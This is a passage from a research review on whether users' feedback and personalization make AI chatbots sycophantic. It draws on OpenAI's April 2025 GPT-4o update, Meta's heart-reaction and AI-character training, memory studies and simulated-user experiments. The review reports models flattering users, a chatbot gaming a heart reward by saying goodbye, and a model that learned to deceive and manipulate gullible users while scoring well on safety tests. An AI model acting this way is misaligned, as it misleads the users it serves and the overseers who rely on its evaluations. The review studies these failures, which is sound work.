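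People can also correct for flattery only if they notice it. Many of Cheng and colleagues' participants called the assistant that always took their side "objective" or "fair", about as often as those whose assistant criticized them. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) found much warier users on Reddit's ChatGPT forum, where they collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. Some users proposed bad business ideas to see whether ChatGPT would object, and others checked its praise against Claude or Gemini. Many found the compliments at the start of replies irritating. But people coping with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought affirming replies for emotional support. Because the researchers searched for words related to sycophancy, they would have missed users who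 enjoyed the flattery without recognizing it.

Rating a reply is different from returning to the assistant, which can depend on how the advice turned out. Cheng and colleagues asked people whether they would use the assistant again, but only minutes after the chat. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants made a choice that might take effect, but within the same hour or so. Neither team followed people long enough to see whether flattered users keep returning. When Conlon and Schwardmann's participants could choose which tasks to discuss with an assistant, they more often picked complex tasks and those with a correct answer, and less often picked moral ones, which suggests they wanted help more than reassurance.

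### The protests over GPT-4o

Some users have publicly shown that they wanted to keep GPT-4o. OpenAI withdrew the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5, and restored it for paying subscribers after an outcry. It removed the model again on 13 February 2026. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as brainstorming creative ideas to other models. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes GPT-4o's manner as people-pleasing and reports that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day.

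*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyses 1,482 posts by protesters using the hashtag #Keep4o. In 402 of them (27%), people expressed an attachment to GPT-4o, such as companionship. Others had built their work routines around it or objected that OpenAI had taken away their choice. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) covers a much larger set of posts. About 30% of them dealt with people's experiences of GPT-4o or their trust in OpenAI, and roughly 10% with users' rights and AI governance.

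Users described GPT-4o's warmth in more than one language. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who cried all morning over losing a model that felt like a friend, and an English speaker who compared it to losing a companion. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users were building their own versions before the model's final withdrawal. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) raises the possibility that the protests expressed grief over a lost attachment, not a judgment that the newer models were less capable.

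The protests are a poor guide to how many people want a flattering assistant, because people who were content with GPT-5 had little reason to post. But the 0.1% figure probably understates GPT-4o's appeal, because people on free accounts could no longer choose it. Someone can also miss a warm manner without wanting false praise. When Conlon and Schwardmann's participants used GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 without knowing which was which, they found GPT-5.2 more useful and more enjoyable, and were about 5 percentage points more likely to want it again. So a small group may feel strongly about a model that most people like slightly less in a blind test.

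### Have models become more agreeable?

If users' choices were steadily pushing models towards flattery, newer models should flatter more than older ones. Conlon and Schwardmann checked this by sending 60 standard opening messages, one for each leaning in each task, to 102 other models from 17 companies. The models included those behind the leading chat products in September 2026.

All 102 models gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. A few of the earliest models were moderately less sycophantic than those that followed, but the researchers found no significant trend after 2024. The share of supporting arguments fell by a statistically insignificant 0.24 percentage points a year. The researchers also found no significant trend in how much the models agreed with users or flattered them. All the models were less sycophantic than the assistant that the researchers had deliberately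 made more sycophantic.

The comparison covers only first replies to questions about economic decisions, so it could miss a rise in flattery about people's relationships or talents. The grader found no arguments on either side in about 27% of cases. The researchers counted these replies as evenly balanced, which may have hidden some differences. They also had to switch to a newer grading model for the models they added after April 2026.

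*The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, reports a less steady trend. The average sycophancy score rose from 1.43 for Gemini 2.0 to 1.83 for Gemini 2.5, then fell to 1.48 for Gemini 3.0, which is statistically indistinguishable from the Gemini 2.0 score. The rise to Gemini 2.5 was small on average but larger in certain categories and model variants. Steady pressure from users would be unlikely to produce this rise and fall by itself, but changes in how Google trained each generation could.

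Users' preferences could still be pushing models towards agreement even though the trend is flat. Companies may be counteracting that pressure, particularly since OpenAI had to withdraw an overly flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025. Models may also have already reached the level of agreement that users like by the start of 2024 and stayed there.

Building a longer record from older benchmarks would also be hard. In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identified five ways of measuring sycophancy, from asking a model "Are you sure?" to giving it a user's biography and seeing whether its opinions shift. A model could improve on one measure and get worse on another. None of the methods they reviewed measured whether people perceived the replies as sycophantic.

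Another way to look for users' influence is to follow one model through its training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, did this with three small open models whose developers had released versions from each stage. They used three benchmarks, which test whether a model abandons correct answers, echoes users' opinions and protects users' self-image. The scores on the last of these were typical in one respect, in that the preference stage made little difference:

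| Model | After pretraining | After fine-tuning on examples | After training on preferences | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Across all three benchmarks, training on preferences raised sycophancy in four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, but most of the sycophancy was present before that training. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training examples may matter more than people's preferences. The scores after pretraining are a rough guide, because a model at that stage needs a different kind of prompt and often writes incoherent replies. Researchers also disagree about how sycophantic pretrained models are. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out that an early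 finding of sycophancy in pretrained models did not hold for OpenAI's models.

People's preferences could still have contributed to the fine-tuning stage indirectly, if the examples came from older models that had learned from people's ratings to flatter. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, the flattery would then appear to come from the examples, although it began with the ratings. The comparison also can't show what happens when a company adds a reward based on its own users' clicks, as OpenAI did for the April 2025 update.

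## What happened when companies trained models on users' reactions?

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that it had trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It withdrew the update within days, after users complained that ChatGPT had become absurdly flattering. Meta has also used people's reactions to train chatbots, once in a controlled test and once in a process that it repeated for 15 versions. Meta's researchers have published the reward weights and the results of tests on live users, details that are missing from OpenAI's account.

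### The reward that OpenAI added

By the time OpenAI withdrew the April update, it had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year. For each update, engineers test many small changes separately and then combine them into one model. The April changes were supposed to make better use of users' feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial by itself.

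One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. According to OpenAI, these clicks are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies, so it probably increased the sycophancy.

An invented example shows how an extra reward can have this effect. Suppose ChatGPT could give the kayak user a candid reply, which mentions the closed season, or a flattering one, which doesn't. The primary signal scores the candid reply 0.60 and the flattering one 0.50. The thumbs signal scores them 0.50 and 0.80. If the primary signal has a weight of 1 and the thumbs signal has a weight of w, the total scores are

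candid reply: 0.60 + 0.50w

flattering reply: 0.50 + 0.80w

The flattering reply scores higher than the candid one when 0.30w is greater than 0.10, which means w is above one third. At w = 1/3, the thumbs signal has only a quarter of the total weight. The candid reply leads by 0.70 to 0.66 when w is 0.2, but the flattering reply leads by 0.90 to 0.85 when w is 0.5.

Reinforcement learning would magnify these small gaps. With a light penalty for straying from the starting model (a β of 0.02), a model that starts out equally likely to give either reply would end up giving the candid one about 88% of the time when w is 0.2, and the flattering one about 92% of the time when w is 0.5. In the second case, the primary signal would still score the candid reply higher, but would have too little weight to determine the outcome.

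The weight needed to flip a ranking depends on the question. If someone asks ChatGPT to check a sum, the primary signal might score a correct reply 0.90 and a flattering but wrong one 0.10. With the same thumbs scores as before, w would have to exceed about 2.7 for the wrong reply to rank higher. An update could therefore leave a model's arithmetic intact while changing its advice about people's plans, which can't be checked against a correct answer. This may partly explain why OpenAI's standard tests, which include maths and coding, generally looked good.

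The example also shows how several individually harmless changes could do harm together. At a weight of 0.2, the thumbs signal adds 0.06 in the flattering reply's favor, which isn't enough to overcome the candid reply's lead of 0.10. Suppose another new reward adds 0.05 in the flattering reply's favor, which also isn't enough by itself. Engineers who tested each reward separately would see the candid reply win both times, but with both rewards in place, the flattering reply wins by 0.01.

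### Why OpenAI released the update anyway

Before a release, OpenAI runs A/B tests, in which it gives a small number of users the new model and compares their reactions with those of other users. Drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that in April the company tested a handful of candidates that had scored well for intelligence and safety. Users preferred the replies of a version that staff called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

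The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and too effusive in validating users. OpenAI went with the test results over the team's judgment.

The published accounts differ on how clear the team's warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI's release checks didn't include a sycophancy test, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI has since added one.

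The A/B tests were poorly suited to catching the problem. They measured thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, side-by-side choices, and how much people used the model. A model trained to get thumbs-ups should do well on a test that counts them, even if its advice has got worse.

OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday 25 April, and vocal users complained right away. One of them asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. This quickly reduced the flattery but did not change the model's weights. On Monday the company began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

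Clicks and return visits helped get HH released, and complaints helped get it withdrawn. The people who complained may not have been typical users, but they may have noticed a problem that a rating of one reply can't capture, since a compliment that is pleasant once can become irritating by the tenth chat. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the withdrawal, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

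### How much of the flattery came from the clicks?

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's teams examined how they had made HH and concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI is more cautious in its own explanation, which is that the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was one of several changes that may each have contributed. It adds that memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases.

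The new reward may not have been the only cause. OpenAI went back to a version that it had released in late March and that staff called GG. After the withdrawal, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the last couple of updates, which included GG, had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose the model's gains in maths, science and coding. If the thumbs reward was new in HH, something else must have made GG sycophantic.

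It is not entirely clear how new the reward was. Willison (2025), writing about OpenAI's explanation, was surprised that OpenAI seemed not to have used the clicks this way before, because it had been collecting them for a couple of years. But OpenAI's first statement describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a normal part of teaching its models how to behave. Earlier models may have learned from the clicks in some other way, for example through the choice of training examples.

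This distinction matters when people blame users' clicks for the most serious harm. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. HH was the default model for only a few days, so it probably accounts for few of these cases.

Users' reactions can also influence a model through business goals. In October 2025, after the complaints about GPT-5's colder manner, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told employees that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A goal like this gives employees a reason to make the model more pleasing, even if nobody trains it on thumbs-up ratings.

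### Meta's test with heart reactions

A test at Meta isolates the effect of users' reactions much better. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a Meta Llama model, changing only the weight they gave to those reactions. They then tested all three on users of the Meta AI chatbot.

Meta AI users can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, which they do for about 0.1% of messages. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they were a sign that people would come back. A new user whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-ups. This doesn't prove that replies that get hearts bring people back, because users who give hearts may have liked the chatbot more to begin with.

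The researchers trained a reward model on a million conversations to predict whether a reply would get a heart. Hearts were rare, so they raised the share of replies with hearts to 10% of the examples. The reward model scored a reply that had received a heart above one that hadn't about 85% of the time. It was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones. It also sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because people rarely give hearts to refusals.

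Han and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the three versions. For each prompt, the model wrote four replies and learned from the one with the highest score. The weights for helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight for hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each reward had its own set of prompts, so when hearts had a higher weight, a smaller share of the training went to helpfulness and safety.

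| | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are rare, so a 28% increase means about 1,280 per million prompts instead of 1,000. Each version answered at least a million prompts, which was enough to make the larger increase clear. The smaller increase is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to almost 19%.

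Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% for the middle version and 16% for the version with the highest heart weight. These percentages are hard to interpret because only differences between Bradley–Terry scores are meaningful. The 0.25 difference for the version with the highest heart weight means that the annotators behind the helpfulness scores would prefer a baseline reply to one of its replies roughly 56 times in 100. For the middle version, they would prefer the baseline reply about 52 times in 100.

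The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. The length of replies hardly changed. When a user thanked the chatbot, for example, the baseline replied with a wish for a wonderful rest of the day, while a version trained on hearts replied with a wish for a day blessed and full of joy. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship.

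### Saying "bye" to win a heart

The versions trained on hearts also learned to say goodbye. People often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and replies containing "bye" were about twice as likely as the average reply to receive one. The reward model learned this association, so the chatbot could raise its score by ending conversations early. When one user greeted the chatbot, it replied that it had been nice chatting. Another user typed gibberish several times, and the version with the highest heart weight said goodbye after each message. Both versions trained on hearts also ended their replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline.

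This is reward hacking, since the farewells raised the score without helping anyone. But they probably explain little of the increase in hearts. If about 2% more replies contain "bye", and each of these is twice as likely as the average reply to get a heart, the overall rate should rise by about 2%. Most of the 28% increase must have come from something else, most likely the brighter tone.

Han and colleagues didn't test whether the hearts made the chatbot agree with users who were wrong. Some of the replies their reward model scored highly encouraged users without agreeing with them. One told a user that "the thug life" was only part of their story and urged them to choose a different path. But a reward that barely distinguishes true statements from false would do little to stop a chatbot from cheerfully endorsing a bad plan. The helpfulness reward would have to do that, and it had less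 influence in the versions trained on hearts.

The reward model can also influence which models get released. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in hearts. Han and colleagues suggest using it, alongside checks for helpfulness, accuracy and safety, to block versions that would receive fewer hearts. Users' tastes would then affect the choice of model even if the company had not used hearts to train the candidates.

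### Fifteen versions of Meta's AI characters

Han and colleagues trained their models only once, so they couldn't see what would happen if people's reactions to a new model were used to train another. Meta came closer to a full loop with the AI characters that people create and share on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Each character is a persona with a name, traits and instructions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed the model behind them through 15 versions, from V1 in March 2024 to V15 in March 2025. The first seven came before the public launch in July 2024. Meta's stated aim was to make the characters more engaging.

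After the launch, the development of each version went roughly like this:

1. Meta collected people's conversations with the current version.
2. It filtered them for privacy and safety, removed near-duplicates and balanced the sample, partly to stop popular characters from dominating it.
3. Paid annotators compared pairs of replies and picked the more engaging one. They also rewrote poor replies and chatted with characters themselves.
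4. Researchers trained reward models on the annotators' choices.
5. Existing models wrote several replies to each of a set of real users' prompts. The researchers kept the highest-scoring reply as a training example if its score was high enough.
6. They trained the next version on these and other examples, then used reinforcement learning to improve it further.
7. They compared it with the current version in a seven-day A/B test.

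Users influenced this process without rating anything. They wrote the characters' descriptions, which were part of each prompt, and their messages made up much of the rest of the prompt. Meta also learned from their behaviour in the A/B tests which versions held people's attention.

The main reward, however, came from the paid annotators. Meta tried models that predicted users' signals, including hearts, thumbs-ups, thumbs-downs and whether someone would continue the conversation within ten minutes. It kept only the predictions of thumbs-ups and continued chats, and used them only as extra scores for selecting examples in step 5.

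Nie and colleagues explain that these signals were too easy to exploit in reinforcement learning. Users often gave a thumbs-up to a character's final answer but not to its clarifying questions, so a model trained to win thumbs-ups would ask too few questions. Users also tended to react at the end of a chat, when flattery, thanks and good wishes are common. Nie and colleagues link this habit to the sycophancy that OpenAI had reported. The balance of positive and negative reactions also differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model could predict reactions by recognizing the type of chat, without judging the reply.

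Meta asked the annotators to judge which reply was more engaging, so they were in effect standing in for users, and their choices are related to users' tastes. But they were paid and worked under written guidelines, so their choices can't show what would have happened if users' clicks had been the main reward.

### How one version influenced the next

Two of Meta's experiments suggest that each version changed the data that trained the next. In one, researchers trained two copies of the same starting model, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In an A/B test, people used the copy trained on the latest prompts 10.6% more, and 1.6% more regularly. A company that wants engagement therefore has good reason to train each model on conversations with the one before.

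In the other experiment, the researchers removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so that emojis couldn't directly raise the score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. According to Nie and colleagues, the model was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversations it trained on. The reward model may also have given higher scores to cheerful wording that tends to come with emojis. If the copying explanation is right, an old model's habits can pass to a new one through the conversation history and grow stronger without being rewarded.

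The annotators' choices also went out of date quickly. When annotators chatted with characters live, a reward model trained on data up to September 2024 predicted 61% of their choices from the September batch. It predicted only 50 to 51% for the October, November and December batches, about the same as chance. Nie and colleagues suggest that the data had shifted, as one would expect if the characters were changing. A company therefore can't collect people's preferences once and rely on them for later models.

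### More engaging, but not always

Meta measured the breadth and depth of engagement. Breadth is how regularly people use the characters, averaged over everyone in the test. Depth is how much people use them, averaged over those who use them at all. Before each release, Meta also calculated how often a reward model scored the new version's reply above the old version's reply to the same prompt. It calculated this win rate separately for conversations with the public and with internal testers.

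| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth | Win rate, public conversations | Win rate, internal conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| V9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| V10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| V11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| V12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| V13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| V14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
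| V15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Most versions were more engaging than the ones they replaced, but V12 was not. It had the highest win rate on public conversations, yet people used it no more regularly than V11, and those who did use it used it less. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed V12 towards replies that the reward model scored unreliably.

After V12, Meta decided to keep win rates below 65%, but a high win rate is not always a bad sign. V11 and V14 both exceeded 65% on public conversations, and V14 had the largest gain in breadth of any version. V12 stands out more for the 27-point gap between its two win rates, compared with about 11 points for V14 and 3 for V11.

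The characters also became more positive. Nie and colleagues used another model to grade the sentiment of replies. The share graded as positive rose from 47.3% for V1 to 55.6% for V7 and 63.0% for V8. More than half of this rise came before the public launch, when Meta relied mainly on annotators and internal testers, so the public's reactions can't explain most of it. The largest single jump came with V8, but its A/B test found no significant change in engagement, so it isn't clear that the added positivity made people use the characters more.

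Some of the other changes were clearly improvements. In tests where people mildly challenged the characters, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% for V2 to 5.8% for V8. A user who created a grumpy character was therefore more likely to get one that stayed grumpy. Replies also became less preachy, but measures of tone can't distinguish between fewer needless lectures and fewer objections when a user was about to do something unwise.

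### Could users' choices have done this alone?

The heart test is the best evidence that users' reactions can change a model, because the three versions differed only in the weight on hearts. The change was large for a single round of training, but it was mainly in tone. One round can't show whether the effect would grow, level off or reverse if Meta kept retraining on new hearts.

Meta updated its characters many times, but it changed too much else between versions to isolate the effect of users' choices. Engagement rose in V9 and V10 partly because the characters could now create images. Meta also changed its reinforcement learning method, which raised breadth by 1.5% in a separate test, and revised the questions it asked annotators. Even if the characters became more flattering, users' choices would be only one of several possible causes.

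Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a slight preference for validating replies, which seems too weak to explain OpenAI's trouble by itself. How a company uses such a preference may matter more than its strength. In the invented example, the same thumbs scores left the ranking unchanged at a weight of 0.2 and reversed it at 0.5.

Choosing which model to release could also turn a slight preference into a lasting trend. Suppose that OpenAI builds five candidates whose flattery varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and that users prefer the most flattering one. If OpenAI always releases the users' favourite, the released model will on average be about 1.16 points more flattering than a typical candidate. If the next five candidates are built on that model, flattery will rise by another 1.16 points on average, and it will keep rising until users no longer prefer the most flattering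 candidate or the company overrules them.

None of the three cases shows a rise like this over many generations. GPT-4o comes closest, since Altman considered at least two versions in a row too sycophantic, but OpenAI was changing the model's memory, data and rewards at the same time.

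## Does adapting to each user make a model more flattering?

OpenAI has said that memory sometimes made GPT-4o more sycophantic. A stored profile can change a model's replies without retraining, and training on feedback can also teach a model to treat different users differently. Researchers have mostly studied these two effects separately.

### Two weeks of real conversations

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) used real chat histories. For two weeks, 38 US college students asked GPT 4.1 Mini whatever they would normally ask an AI. Each student had one continuous conversation with the model and sent 90 messages on average.

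The researchers then gave five models ten everyday disputes adapted from r/AmITheAsshole, in which the forum had blamed the person asking. Each ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?" A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest the person had done anything wrong. The models answered with no background, with a student's chat history, or with a memory profile that a model had condensed from that history.

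| Model | Sycophantic replies with no background | Change with chat history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

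When given a profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro excused the person in about three-quarters of its replies. The disputes weren't the students' own, so the profiles were very unlikely to contain a good reason to excuse anyone.

MIT News' *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* summarizes the results as greater agreement in four of the five models, with the largest effect from the profile. The profile did not have the largest effect in Llama 4 Scout, but that model's results are shaky because the researchers had to discard the 38% of students' histories that made it write gibberish.

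It isn't clear that the personal information itself caused the increase. The profile came with an instruction to personalize the reply, and Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the information about the user. Unrelated conversations that contained nothing about the student also raised agreement, by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 in Llama 4 Scout.

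The students also read short explanations of policies on ten US political topics, such as immigration and taxes. For each topic, Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT 4.1 Mini had written one explanation with the student's chat history and one without. The students rated on a four-point scale how closely each explanation matched their own views. On average, the history made no significant difference to the ratings.

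The history did make a difference when the model could work out a student's politics. The researchers asked the models to guess each student's views and had the students grade the guesses. When a guess was very accurate, the history moved the explanations about a quarter to half a point closer to the student's views than it did when the model declined to guess. GPT 4.1 Mini's guesses were at least somewhat accurate for 71% of students, and Claude's for 45%.

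Jain and colleagues couldn't test the memory features of commercial chatbots because companies don't offer them through their APIs. They built a simple version instead. A company's own system might do better or worse.

### What a profile adds

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with invented users and 3,298 messages, each written to tempt a model into agreeing with a particular user. They measured how often a model failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. Placing the user's profile directly before the message raised this rate by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

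Somebody else's profile made little difference, so the models were responding to the profile's content and not just its presence. The increase shrank to between 2.4 and 3.5 points when a long conversation separated the profile from the message. A long conversation about maths, science and coding, with no profile, slightly reduced inappropriate agreement. This conflicts with Jain and colleagues' finding that unrelated text can increase it, perhaps because their unrelated conversations included more writing tasks and general questions.

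The wording of the message mattered more than the profile. With no profile, the models agreed inappropriately 34.2% of the time when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% when the user seemed open to it. A model could therefore still adapt to what people want to hear even if a company switched off its memory.

*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect, an average "degradation" of 61.7% from sycophantic bias across 13 models. The figure is based on another model's grades of how far each reply drifted towards the user's preferences, compared with a general reply to the same question. Converted to a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 means no drift, the grades averaged about 87 with no user information, 67 with memories of past chats, 31 with a profile and 25 with both.

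The 61.7 points are the gap between the first and last of these scores. They don't mean that 61.7% of replies became sycophantic, and they aren't comparable with Bhattacharjee and colleagues' 7 points, which count replies that let a bad claim pass. The high starting score is partly built into the measure, because a model that knows nothing about a user has little to drift towards.

Wang and colleagues reversed the preference in a user's profile, so that someone who had favoured option A now favoured option B. The replies switched to the opposite side 94.8% of the time. If the question has a factual answer, at least one of the two opposing replies must have been misleading.

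Personalization also narrowed the advice people got. For each of 100 open-ended questions, the researchers listed the suggestions that would be useful to a particular user. The models made about 81% of these suggestions when they had no user information, but 40% when they had a profile and memories. Which suggestions went missing depended partly on the user's age, gender and health, so this narrowing is different from everyone's answers becoming alike.

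The way a system stores memories can also affect how often a model agrees with a user's mistakes. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) describes tests in which a user had expressed a misconception in earlier chats. Models with a memory system agreed with the misconception more often than models given the old chats themselves, and much of the increase came from the step that extracts memories. In an earlier version of the paper, the rate on science questions was two to four times that of models using chat history. One possible reason is that a summary keeps the user's belief but drops the assistant's objection. For example, the kayak user's summary might include her plan to start a rental business and her liking for encouragement, but leave out the months when the reservoir is closed.

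Turning memory off reduces sycophancy but doesn't eliminate it. In *PersistBench* (2026), five models failed a sycophancy test about 30% of the time without any memories. That may be a slight overestimate, because the grading model had access to the user's stored beliefs and may have marked some replies as sycophantic when they matched those beliefs by chance.

### Gentler replies that still disagree

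A model can sound more sympathetic without changing its position to suit the user. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) measures tone and substance separately in nine models, using 500 personas built from random combinations of age, education, personality and similar traits. Another model compared replies written with and without a persona. The percentages below are the share of comparisons in which the personalized reply showed more of the quality being measured, so 50% means personalization made no difference.

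| Quality | Disputes from r/AmITheAsshole | Personal advice |
|---|---|---|
| Validates the user's emotions | 63.8% | 65.8% |
| Hedges or defers | 68.3% | 70.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 50.9% | 26.8% |

The personalized replies were gentler in both settings. In the disputes, they blamed the user about as much as the ordinary replies did. In personal advice, they were considerably more likely to question how the user had described the problem. The model could use a persona to explain the user's view of the problem, for example by suggesting that an anxious person might be overestimating a risk.

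In debates, personalization had the opposite effect. When a user said they strongly disagreed with the model's argument, the personalized reply was more open to the user's position in 72.6% of comparisons. Kelley and Riedl think models take on the role a conversation implies, so personal details make an adviser more probing and a debating partner more accommodating.

In longer debates, a single model, Qwen3 235B, defended a position for ten rounds. It conceded more often when the challenger argued from invented personal experience, but not significantly more often when it was given the challenger's persona. A user who describes a night on the ward may therefore sway an assistant more than a line in its memory saying that the user is a nurse.

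Kelley and Riedl's result for disputes seems to contradict that of Jain and colleagues, who used the same forum and found that profiles made models much more likely to excuse people. Jain and colleagues told the models to personalize their answers using the profile, while Kelley and Riedl didn't tell them how to use the persona. Kelley and Riedl's random personas also included nothing about what the user had discussed or believed. If these differences explain the conflict, a company could avoid much of the problem by changing how it tells a model to use information about the user. But the two teams also tested different models, so this explanation needs a direct test.

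### Training on users who can be misled

In all these studies, the model's weights stay the same. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when training changes them. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training, and repeated four steps:

1. The model held thousands of conversations with simulated users, played by another language model.
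2. The simulated users rated the replies from their own point of view.
3. The researchers labelled the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as liked and the worst-rated sixteenth as disliked.
4. They trained the model to make replies like the liked ones more probable and replies like the disliked ones less probable, then started again with the new model.

The training method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, learns from single conversations marked good or bad, so it suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

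The conversations covered emotional support, political questions, ticket booking and advice about risky choices. When all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds. It encouraged harmful habits, agreed with extreme political views and told users that failed bookings had gone through.

Williams and colleagues then made the emotional support setting more realistic by having most users reward good advice. Before each conversation, the model read a memory of the user, which suggested either a gullible person or an independent one. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the model learned to validate their harmful impulses while behaving well with the rest. In one pair of conversations, two users with the same name each wrote that he had been shouting at his colleagues and his wife. The model helped the independent user look for the causes of his anger,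 but told the gullible one that his staff and family were to blame.

A hypothetical example shows how a model can learn to flatter even if only 2% of users are gullible. Suppose gullible users approve of 90% of flattering replies and 40% of candid ones, while other users approve of 20% of flattering replies and 80% of candid ones. A model that can't tell users apart gets more approval by flattering everyone only if more than about 55% of them are gullible. A model that can tell them apart gets the most approval by flattering only the gullible users, however few there are. If 2% of users are gullible, this raises overall approval from 79.2%, the rate when every reply is candid, to 80.2%. A company might welcome that gain without learning that it came from flattery.

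Memory isn't essential for this. In follow-up experiments where half the users were gullible, the model could also learn from subtle differences in people's opening messages, though it sometimes had a little more trouble telling users apart.

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the behaviour by adding standard safety data to each round of training. This did little to reduce the harm, even when safety data made up three-quarters of the total. But it improved the model's scores on tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was. The version trained with 2% gullible users scored about the same on these tests as before training, probably because the test questions contained no sign that the user was gullible.

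They also used GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations with harmful replies from the training data. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked well in every situation. In the booking conversations, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead began talking people out of booking. That is harder for a filter to catch, since raising doubts about a trip can be good advice.

The experiment is better evidence of what training on approval can do than of how often that happens. The researchers had a language model play gullible users instead of using real ones. Apart from the attempted fixes, these simulated users' approval was the only reward. In Meta's test with hearts, by contrast, most of the reward came from helpfulness and safety. Williams and colleagues argue that their result would hold even if only a small minority of real users rewarded harmful replies. That is plausible,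 but a company's other rewards might outweigh that minority's effect on the model.

### Scoring replies for one person at a time

Researchers have built reward models that score a reply for a particular user, or for a group of users with similar tastes, instead of for everyone at once. If r(A, u) is the score of reply A for user u, the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

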